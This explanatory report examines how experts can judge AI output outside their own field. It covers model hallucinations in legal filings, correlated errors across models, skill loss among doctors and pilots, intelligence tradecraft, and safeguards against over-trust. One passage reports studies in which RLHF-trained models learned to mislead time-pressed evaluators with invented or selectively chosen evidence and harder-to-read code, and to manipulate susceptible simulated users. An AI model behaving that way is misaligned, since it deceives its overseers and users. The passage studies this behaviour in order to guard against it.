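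A Lean proof changes what a person has to check but doesn't remove the need to check. As mvidmar explains in the newsletter *The AI Architect*, Lean guarantees that the proof is valid for the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the problem mathematicians cared about or that the argument is new. For example, if the formal version assumes two conditions that no object can meet together, the theorem will be true but apply to nothing. A mathematician therefore still has to read the definitions and the statement, which is usually far less work than reading the whole proof. Like the path drawn through a maze in Fok and Weld's example, a Lean proof makes one part of the answer quick to verify.

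As of October 2026, 719 manuscripts remained in the collection, and a computer had checked the logic behind fewer than half of the main results. Independent mathematicians had not confirmed the collection as a whole. The advisory panel that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One sign error in a day is weak evidence of how many errors remain in the unformalised papers, because nobody knows how thoroughly anyone had searched them. A physicist who wants to build on one of these results should first check whether it has a Lean proof, then ask a specialist whether the formal statement is the one she needs.

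### How can a novice judge between experts?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman examines the general problem of how a novice can decide which of two experts to believe when they disagree about a question in their field. If she could judge the claims directly, she would not need the experts. Goldman calls claims that only an expert can assess "esoteric" and claims that the novice can assess herself "exoteric".

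He considers five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, assessments by qualified judges (including degrees and other credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past performance. An expert who asks a model about something outside her field is in the novice's position, and several of these kinds of evidence are less useful for judging a model than for judging a person.

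Goldman suggests that a novice who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers the other's objections while the other does not. He is wary of judging experts by quick, smooth replies, since these may reflect debating style. The problem is worse with a model, because it answers almost every objection quickly and smoothly. A model can also be biased through sycophancy, which the user herself triggers, even though it has no career to protect.

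Goldman is more hopeful about track records. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day, so a claim that only experts could assess at first can later be checked by anyone. An expert could test a model in a similar way, by asking it questions from the unfamiliar field to which a colleague already has confirmed answers. The test has to be fairly long. If the model gets all of 20 questions right, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If it gets all of 60 right, the limit falls to about 5%. Even then, the result applies only to similar questions and to that version of the model.

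### Reputation and internal consistency

Most people don't run such tests. They look at who is speaking, or at whether the answer hangs together.

Readers can rely on a source's reputation instead of checking a claim only if someone behind that source has checked it. In December 2025 an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 over a filing with false citations and quotations. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, the partner had generated text with ChatGPT and knew that other partners would review it. They did, but the lead lawyer didn't regard reading the cases as part of his final review, and none of the other lawyers behind the filing had read them either.

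A specialised tool's reputation can mislead in the same way. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research products produced false material at rates of 17% to 33% even though they retrieve real documents. Court orders can also contain invented material. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi federal judge. The judge had earlier issued an order, drafted by a law clerk with an AI tool, that cited a nonexistent decision and declarations from fictitious people.

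An internal contradiction shows that at least one part of an answer is wrong, but a consistent answer may still be entirely wrong. In *Mata*, the lawyers submitted copies of the supposed opinions after the court questioned the cases they had cited. ChatGPT had written both the citations and the opinions, so the match between them was little evidence that the cases were real.

Asking a model the same question many times can expose some errors, because invented details often change from one answer to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this to develop a method that measures how much the answers vary in meaning, described in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. The method is designed to detect arbitrary errors and will miss those that a model repeats every time.

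A skilled reader can also miss an error in a consistent argument. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt discusses AI proofs from an earlier test. The article describes models citing a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or making a crucial mistake deep in a long, tedious calculation. A reader who checks only whether each part fits the next would probably accept the misquoted result, since it fits the argument.

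### When two models agree

Asking a second model seems to give the expert the same kind of check that Goldman's novice gets from other experts. Goldman argues that another person's agreement adds evidence only if that person would have been less likely to agree had the first expert been wrong. Disciples who repeat whatever their teacher says therefore add no evidence, however many of them there are.

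Models learn from overlapping text, and developers train them in similar ways. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. Mistakes were more similar among models from the same developer, and also among larger and more accurate models, even from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend and finds that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them.

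In an invented example, two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the questions. If their errors are correlated, both could be wrong on 12% and, in those cases, choose the same wrong option 60% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
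| Different answers | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| Chance that a shared answer is right | 98% | 91% |
| Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats | 7% | 36% |

When the models' errors are correlated, agreement still raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 91%. But an expert who assumed the errors were independent would expect one shared answer in 50 to be wrong, when it would really be one in 11. Disagreement is more useful, because she then knows where to look. The 60% figure comes from test questions rather than professional work, and models may share more errors on an obscure question if they all learned about it from the same few pages.

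Using a model to check another model's text, or its own, can go badly wrong. In the New York trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude, which had written the draft, to correct them, and filed the result unread. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). In both cases, a database lookup would have been a better check, because a database of real decisions doesn't make them up, as models tend to.

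### Judging answers beyond one's competence

Training on human approval can make wrong answers harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks that are hard to judge quickly. Models either answered questions about a long story and argued for their answers, or wrote computer programs. Paid evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct. The researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF, which trains a model on human preferences.

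After training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the story questions and 18.3 for the programs. On the story questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with evidence it had invented or picked selectively from the story. The programs became harder to read, and more of the faulty ones passed the evaluators' simple tests. The training rewarded outputs that looked right, although nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone.

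The result is stronger evidence that the mechanism exists than that current products behave this way. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and larger models might have learned to do the tasks instead of only appearing to. The evaluators also had little time, and would presumably have caught more errors with a few hours. The comparison is also between two different sets of wrong outputs, so if training corrected some obvious mistakes and introduced some subtle ones, the average mistake would be harder to spot even if the model's arguments had become no more persuasive. Later work supports the general concern but does not repeat the experiment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who were susceptible,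 even when only 2% of users were.

People judge claims they cannot check more accurately when someone argues the other side. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to answer questions about stories they had not read, with human advisers who had read them. Judges who heard one adviser, arguing for an answer that might be wrong, chose correctly 74% of the time. Judges who heard two advisers on opposite sides chose correctly 84% of the time. Although these judges could not read the whole story, each adviser could show them passages that hurt the other's case. An expert who asks one model for one answer is closer to the judges who heard one adviser.

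People who lack the relevant knowledge can also fail to benefit from good advice. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Bean and others in which members of the public used leading models to identify a described patient's illness and decide where to seek care. The models did better alone than the people using them, who did no better than people using their usual resources. A cardiologist asking about skin disease would know better than these participants what to mention and which follow-up questions to ask, though not as well as a dermatologist would.

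### When the skill to check fades

If experts stop practising a task because a system does it for them, they may lose the ability to notice the system's mistakes. The best-known clinical evidence comes from four Polish centres that, in late 2021, began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

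Critics have pointed out that the study could not show that AI caused the drop. It did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, or to examinations with or without AI in the later one. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. Since such systems usually raise detection, something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have become less attentive when the system was off, which would do the same harm to patients but might be easier to reverse.

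Aviation has a longer history with the problem. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots were still fairly good at reading the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same is true of doctors and lawyers, they may lose the judgement they need to catch a model's mistakes before they lose routine technique.

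People early in their careers may never acquire the skill. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics practice with or without GPT-4. Compared with students without access, those using an ordinary chat version did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. A school exam is very different from legal or medical work, but the experiment was randomised, so it gives stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study.

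Hospitals could get similarly firm evidence by switching the system off for a random sample of examinations and tracking each doctor's results over several years. Without this evidence, a doctor has no good way to estimate d, her chance of catching the system's next mistake. She will probably keep using the figure from when she last worked without the system.

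## How do intelligence analysts use model output when the truth comes late or never?

Intelligence analysts often judge things that nobody can confirm at the time, such as whether a foreign government intends to attack its neighbour. The answer may come out years later, when an official defects or an archive opens, or never. An assessment can also change the outcome it predicts. If analysts warn of an attack and the threatened country reinforces its border, the attacker may back down, and nobody will learn whether the warning was right.

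Nobody can calculate adoption and resistance rates for most of this work because the correct answers aren't known. Agencies instead rely heavily on tradecraft, the profession's term for rules about how analysts reach and present their judgements. A model can write text that appears to follow those rules without anyone having done the thinking they require.

### What the US standard requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the American rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203 (Intelligence Community Directive 203). *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the standards to a law Congress passed in 2004, after a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes.

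Four of the directive's nine tradecraft standards matter most here. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including each source's access, motives and possible bias. They must explain how uncertain their main judgements are, and why. They must separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. They must also assess plausible alternative explanations and name the signs that would make each one more or less likely.

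The directive also defines probability words. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts must distinguish the probability of an event from their confidence in the basis for the judgement, and may not put both in one sentence.

### How a draft can meet the standard in form only

In a hypothetical case, an analyst covers a country whose army has moved two brigades towards a disputed river. She gives a model 40 reports and asks whether an attack will follow within three months. The model returns a tidy draft with citations, a section headed "Evidence", a probability and a list of alternatives.

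The draft accurately cites five real reports that the army has cancelled leave. But four of them repeat the same informant, who belongs to an exile party that wants weapons from the analyst's government. Reports often disguise an informant's identity, so the text she gave the model may not show the overlap. Analysts describe sources so that readers can judge how far to trust them, but here the five citations make it look as if several sources agree, when most of the reports rely on one informant with a stake in the matter.

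The section headed "Evidence" says that commanders cancelled leave ahead of the operation. The cancelled leave is information, but the analyst was asked to assess whether there will be an operation. McMahon gives a similar example. A surveillance team reports that a suspected spy ran red lights, drove the wrong way up a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. Summarising this as driving "evasively" interprets his behaviour. McMahon would require an AI tool to quote the source for facts and to cite a basis for any characterisation. That makes it easier to notice when an interpretation is presented as fact, though the analyst still has to open the report.

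The draft calls an attack "likely", a term the directive permits. But the directive also requires the analyst to explain where the uncertainty comes from and what would change it. If she asked the model what the army would do "before the attack", the model may have no better basis for "likely" than her prompt. The right answer might be that the reports can't settle the question. People give that kind of answer less often once a model has given them a definite one, at least in the experiments with film trivia.

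Outcomes rarely show that a probability was wrong. If an analyst gives a 70% chance that an army will attack and it does, the forecast looks good, but so would a forecast of 55%. Suppose events the analyst calls 70% likely happen only 60% of the time. A reviewer would need about 170 such forecasts with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. An analyst who makes 20 of these forecasts a year would take more than eight years to reach that number, and the agency would have replaced its AI model several times by then.

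Finally, the draft dismisses three alternatives in a sentence each: an exercise, pressure ahead of negotiations, and defence against an attack from the other side. Cancelled leave and moving brigades fit an exercise as well as an attack, so nothing in the draft justifies preferring one to the other. A careful analyst would look for evidence that separates them, such as whether the army has moved blood supplies forward, and would consider that the army might have wanted satellites to see the brigades. ICD 203 requires analysts to consider deception, but a model may summarise 40 reports of a movement without addressing that possibility.

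Analysts could produce hollow drafts long before they had chatbots, and compliance with the directive was never perfect. An author who has written and edited thousands of assessments claims in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that a tiny percentage used its probability framework. An editor could once take a full section on alternatives as a sign that someone had spent an afternoon on them, but now a model may have written it in seconds.

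### Did the rules change in 2025 or 2026?

ICD 203 does not mention AI. Since 2015, ODNI has amended it to expand the role of an official who hears complaints about biased analysis and to require annual training, but neither change deals with technology. The directive was still in ODNI's online list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in July 2026, and there is no clear sign of a newer version. A list kept by the Federation of American Scientists shows no amendments, but this is weak evidence that no newer version exists, because the list omits the 2022 amendment.

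A separate directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505, January 2025), sets the rules for AI. Staff remain responsible for analysis they derive from AI and must be able to challenge and reject a system's recommendations. Agencies must design AI tools so that staff can follow ICD 203 where it is relevant. Agencies must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

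The notice rule has gaps. Only the directive's risk management provisions cover free public tools that staff use on the same terms as everyone else, so an analyst who asks a free chatbot for background on the river dispute may not have to disclose it. It is also unclear whether a model that only suggested the question has "substantially influenced" an assessment.

ICD 505's status became less certain on 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum on which ICD 505 builds, along with that memorandum's "associated guidance". NSPM-11 did not name ICD 505 or ICD 203. ICD 505 may survive because it also cites older laws as its authority, but parts of its risk rules come directly from the rescinded framework. NSPM-11 called for a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, after which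 agencies must update their own rules.

According to ExecutiveGov, a narrower standard sets out how agencies should cite open-source and commercial information, including AI-backed services, and replaces a 2017 document that was closed to the public. The standard should help readers see where a claim came from, though it wouldn't show them that four reports share one informant.

### Framing comes before the draft

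In a research note in the June 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, a researcher at the National Intelligence University argues that generative AI shapes how analysts set up a problem and which options they consider, before they reach any conclusion. She compares it to a colleague who influences an analyst's thinking by choosing what to discuss. Unlike a colleague, a model can contribute again at every step of the reasoning, so its influence may build up over a whole line of analysis. She also worries that models pull analysts towards mainstream interpretations, and that junior analysts will learn less if they ask their mentors fewer questions.

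This is her argument, not a measurement or official policy; the note reports no experiment and states that its views are her own. The research on wording gives it some indirect support, since AI agents doing analysis followed the beliefs in their prompts while producing reports that reviewers found little fault with. But those agents took their framing from people, and she is mainly concerned with people taking theirs from AI. A sceptic could add that analysts have always inherited their framing from old reports and senior colleagues, which is why ICD 203 already warns them to be alert to existing positions. The worry about AI is then partly about scale, because a whole agency may consult the same model.

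She recommends that analysts separate the AI's contribution from their own and describe the prompts they used. In the river case, a reviewer who saw the words "before the attack" would know why the draft assumed an attack. Recording only the last prompt could mislead the reviewer, for the same reasons that analysts need to fix the wordings in advance and keep every answer. Prompts can also themselves be secret, since they reveal what an agency wants to know. Nor do they show which idea in the reply stayed with an analyst who wrote the assessment by hand a week later.

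McMahon, a US government analyst who wrote his paper while at Harvard, doubts that analysts can fully disclose how AI contributed to their work. ICD 203 already requires them to describe their methods, and he thinks this could include disclosing the use of AI. But agencies use AI to sort and retrieve data long before analysts see it, so analysts may not know they have anything to disclose.

McMahon puts more weight on the principle that the human analyst owns the analysis. He proposes adding a rule to ICD 203 that analysts using generative AI must rely on their own independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The rule would apply even where nobody recorded a prompt, but analysts can also explain views they have borrowed from a model. McMahon acknowledges that it may become increasingly hard to separate what a tool suggested from what the analyst thinks.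 A stricter test would be to ask the analyst for something the model did not supply, such as the piece of evidence that would change their mind.

Ownership of a judgement also matters to the person reading it. In *ai and expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate because they can't do it first-hand. A minister can't inspect the brigades or question the informant. If the analyst has in turn delegated her judgement to a model, the minister is trusting an assessment that a named person has signed, even though perhaps nobody has weighed the evidence.

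### The case for wider use

The main argument for using models more is that the realistic alternative to an AI summary is often no reading at all. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes a US programme that identifies speakers and translates intercepted speech in more than 90 languages, so that analysts can pick out the relevant fraction of millions of messages. Nobody was going to read all of those messages carefully. ICD 203 partly supports this argument, because it also requires analysis to be timely and to draw on all the available information.

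CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach to AI because none exists, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. His deputy, Michael Ellis, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the agencies could become obsolete if they don't change.

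These arguments are strongest for searching, translating and sorting, where an analyst can check a sample of the results, and much weaker for letting a model propose the judgement. "Course correction" also depends on finding out about mistakes, which is difficult when the truth comes late. Even the gain in speed may be smaller than it looks. The Cipher Brief notes that an analyst may get a machine-generated correlation in seconds and then wait days for other agencies to coordinate or for someone to approve the product.

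### A biased assistant that still helped

Forecasting experiments avoid the problem of missing answers by asking questions whose answers will be known soon. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people recruited online to predict six numbers about five weeks ahead, such as a stock index and the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea. The answers did not exist yet, so neither the participants nor the model could have had them.

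Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo. One group's version had hidden instructions to forecast as the most accurate human forecasters do, by starting from how often similar things have happened (the base rate) and then adjusting. The other group's version had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that was told to give no forecasts. The researchers measured how far each prediction was from the outcome and rescaled these errors to compare them across questions, so lower numbers are better.

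| Question | Error, control group | Error, good assistant | Error, biased assistant | Biased assistant's own forecast, against the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport stock index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 13% too high |
| Migrants arriving by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 471% too high |
| Bitcoin network's computing rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 57% too high |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 46% too high |
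| AI papers published in a month | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 322% too high |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 70% too high |
| Average of all six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | |
| Average without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 | |

The good assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The Bitcoin question complicates this result because it accounted for about half of the total error in the group with the good assistant. Without it, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, and the good one was significantly better. But Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, and difficulty alone doesn't make a question invalid. The biased assistant's users also did better on the stock index and flight questions. With only six questions, which assistant looks better depends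 a good deal on which questions the researchers asked. Both assistants beat the control on average with or without the Bitcoin question.

Extreme answers had already caused trouble, because people could type any number and the groups' raw averages differed by up to a thousandfold on some questions. The researchers therefore limited the influence of the most extreme errors in every group, although they had planned to do so only for the control group. This is a sensible way to compare averages, but an intelligence agency may care most about the rare forecast that is wildly wrong.

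Even a badly biased assistant helped, possibly because most participants had little idea how large the numbers should be and an inflated figure still gave them a sense of scale. They don't seem to have simply copied the figure. If the sense of scale explains the benefit, an analyst who has followed a country for ten years would gain much less, because she already knows the scale and would get only the bias. The participants were members of the public, and the control group also had some form of AI, so the experiment doesn't compare aided analysts with unaided ones.

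### Thirty participants and fifty articles

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to an analyst's actual work. They randomly assigned 30 participants to analyse the same 50 media articles with or without an AI tool that could search the text, summarise it, and pick out names of people and places. Under time pressure, the group with the tool produced better assessments, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. The tool gave participants no new reason to trust their sources, and, reassuringly, they were no more confident in them than the group without it.

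If the groups were equal, each had 15 people. An experiment that small can reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation, and tends to exaggerate any difference it finds. The study scored participants on their agreement with experts. That is a reasonable substitute when the truth is unavailable, but if the experts share a mistaken assumption, participants who share it will score well too. The tool mainly helped people find and condense material. Nitzl and colleagues say it is limited with ambiguous and contradictory information, which is most of what an analyst would have on the river dispute.

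### How good are analysts without AI?

An agency can't tell whether AI assistance helps unless it knows how well its analysts do without it. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian intelligence unit. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and senior analysts were better at it than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was that they expressed more doubt than their record justified, particularly on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy.

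By contrast, Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that 1,894 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries were heavily overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time. A few minutes of training reduced their overconfidence.

The two studies covered different people and tasks, so their results are less contradictory than they look. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own subjects, in reports that colleagues reviewed, and largely chose what to forecast. Friedman's officials answered a fixed set of survey questions alone, and many of them would normally read intelligence rather than write it. Both studies also leave out the hardest cases, because the researchers could score only judgements with a known answer.

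Confident-sounding model output can make an underconfident forecaster more accurate and an overconfident one less accurate. One measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), where lower is better. Suppose an underconfident analyst says 70% for events that happen 85% of the time. If the model's output moves her to 85%, her expected score improves from 0.15 to 0.13. Now suppose an overconfident official says 90% for events that happen 60% of the time. If the same model's output moves him to 99%, his expected score worsens from 0.33 to 0.39. Results from a trial that tested only one of these people would be misleading about the other.

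Standard tradecraft needs a baseline too. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to stop analysts from looking only for support for their favourite explanation. The analyst lists the possible explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the river case, the table would show that cancelled leave is consistent with both an attack and an exercise, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them.

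The evidence that the method makes judgements more accurate than intuition does is poor. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), 50 intelligence analysts worked on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers could calculate. Half had been trained in the method and used it. They were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the other analysts. The test was small and used an artificial problem, so it doesn't show that the method is harmful on real ones. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, and then averaging them across analysts, reduced the error by 61%.

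An agency could therefore draw the wrong conclusion by comparing an AI assistant with the official method. If the method doesn't improve accuracy, outperforming it shows little, and a model that fills in the method's table automatically may only produce the same judgement with better documentation. It would also be unfair to reject a model for errors that unaided analysts make just as often.

Averaging analysts' judgements is probably the harder alternative to beat, because it takes little effort. It works best when analysts make different mistakes, but their mistakes may become more alike if they all consult the same model. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that this made group forecasts less accurate, but their participants were strangers working separately on numerical questions. When analysts in one office read the same 40 reports and the same model's summary of them,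 their mistakes may be less independent, so averaging would cancel out fewer of them.

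## Which safeguards reduce over-trust?

A safeguard against over-trust can also lead an expert to reject good advice. Suppose an expert and a model disagree in 100 cases, and the model is right in 80 of them and the expert in 20. A safeguard that makes her 10 percentage points less likely to switch, whoever is right, preserves two correct answers but prevents eight corrections. To raise accuracy, a safeguard usually has to help experts tell good advice from bad as well as make them more cautious. It also has to be quick enough that busy people will keep using it. Few tests report the effects on right and wrong advice separately, and fewer still measure how long the safeguard takes.

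### General and specific warnings

Many chatbots already show a short warning that they can make mistakes, which is meant to prompt people to check the chatbot's answers. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this with 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three written cases, the students chose between two diagnoses and then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the diagnosis they had not chosen was correct. Students who also saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

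This trial is weaker evidence against warnings than the paper's title suggests. The confidence interval is wide: the warning could have halved the odds of students switching diagnoses or more than doubled them. Students also took little of the advice with or without a warning, so there was little over-trust to reduce. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a switch wasn't clearly a mistake, and the trial can't show whether the warning affected students' use of right and wrong advice differently.

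In *But it sounded confident*, a study of lay people who received medical advice from a chatbot, disclaimers had a modest effect on willingness to seek a second opinion, and the effect depended heavily on the scenario. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They found more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail, which improved error-checking across three kinds of task in one study. A hospital might warn that its model often misses drug interactions when the prompt omits some of the patient's drugs. This tells the doctor what to check, whereas a general warning applies equally to every answer. But someone has to find these weaknesses first, and test for them again whenever the model changes.

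### Training

A 20-hour course did not stop planted errors from misleading the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial had no comparison group of untrained physicians, who might have done worse.

Whether training reduces over-trust probably depends on what it teaches. Writing better prompts is a different skill from noticing a wrong answer, and training in it didn't help the Boston consultants on the task GPT-4 got wrong. Practice with immediate feedback seems more likely to help, since people who received feedback and payment for accuracy rejected more wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Nobody has shown that this benefit carries over to professional work with a model.

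Knowledge of the subject offers some protection. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, reports that experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. A course on AI can't supply that knowledge. It also takes time away from other safeguards. For example, 20 hours is enough for an extra minute of checking on each of 1,200 cases.

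### A traffic light beside each answer

Qazi and colleagues tested a signal that varies from case to case. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without it. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

When physicians in the treatment group opened a recommendation, they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. Beside this was a rating of that recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three models from different developers each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. Under the rules Qazi and colleagues registered in advance, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark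 accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 90%, 85% and 50% average 75%, which gives a red light. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 60% average about 83%, which gives an orange one. A low rating from one model can therefore always prevent a green light, but it can't always produce a red one.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The benefit is statistically significant but could be anywhere from trivial to large. The result also comes from a preprint, posted in June 2026.

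The main aim was to improve performance when the advice was wrong, but it is unclear how much of the 7.6-point gain came from those cases. If the figure averages all six cases and the whole gain came from the three with errors, scores on those three rose by about 15 points. By the same reasoning, planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points per flawed case in the 2025 trial, so the signal might recover roughly half the loss. The comparison is rough because the physicians and the model were different. The gain on the flawed cases would have been larger if the signal also lowered scores where the advice was right, which might have happened if a red light led physicians to reject good advice.

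The trial also can't separate the effects of the two additions. The benchmark figure is the same for every answer, so physicians can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* found that giving physicians additional information did not significantly change their confidence in their decisions. The traffic light therefore probably accounted for most of the effect.

The effect on working time is unclear. Every physician was scheduled for one session of about 75 minutes, regardless of group. Looking at a colour takes a moment, but the benefit presumably comes from re-examining the cases marked red, which takes longer.

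### When the rating models share the error

The registration lists the three rating models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. If the final trial used the same three, one of them had also produced the advice, so only two of the ratings came from other models.

This probably did little harm in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors. GPT-5.1 could rate a planted error as doubtful if it would have given a different answer itself. In ordinary use, the errors would be GPT-5.1's own, so it would be more likely to rate them highly. The other two models might make some of the same mistakes, since models' errors are correlated. The trial therefore tested the traffic light on errors that were probably easier for the models to catch than those in ordinary use.

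Suppose, as an invented example, that the advising model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the light turns red on 90 of the 900 right answers. If the rating models also turn it red on 80 of the wrong answers, 20 of the remaining 830 answers are wrong, or about one in 42. If the rating models share more of the advising model's errors and turn the light red on only 40 of the wrong answers, 60 of the remaining 870 are wrong, or about one in 15. A physician who learned to rely on the light in the first case would then face almost three times the error rate she expected among answers without a red light.

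She could even catch fewer errors than with no light. Suppose she catches 50 of the 100 wrong answers unaided. With the weaker light, she might catch all 40 marked red. To do better, she would still need to catch more than 10 of the other 60, which she may not check because they are marked orange or green.

A hospital can reduce the problem by excluding the model that gave the advice from the rating, and by testing the light on actual errors that model has made. It could also add a check that doesn't depend on a model's output, such as a drug database. If all the models have learned the same outdated guideline, adding a fourth or fifth model will help very little.

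### Who should answer first?

An expert can protect her view from the model's influence by forming it before she reads the model's answer. But if she then shows the model her view, the model's answer may shift toward it. Consulting the model first avoids this, but the answer may then influence her view.

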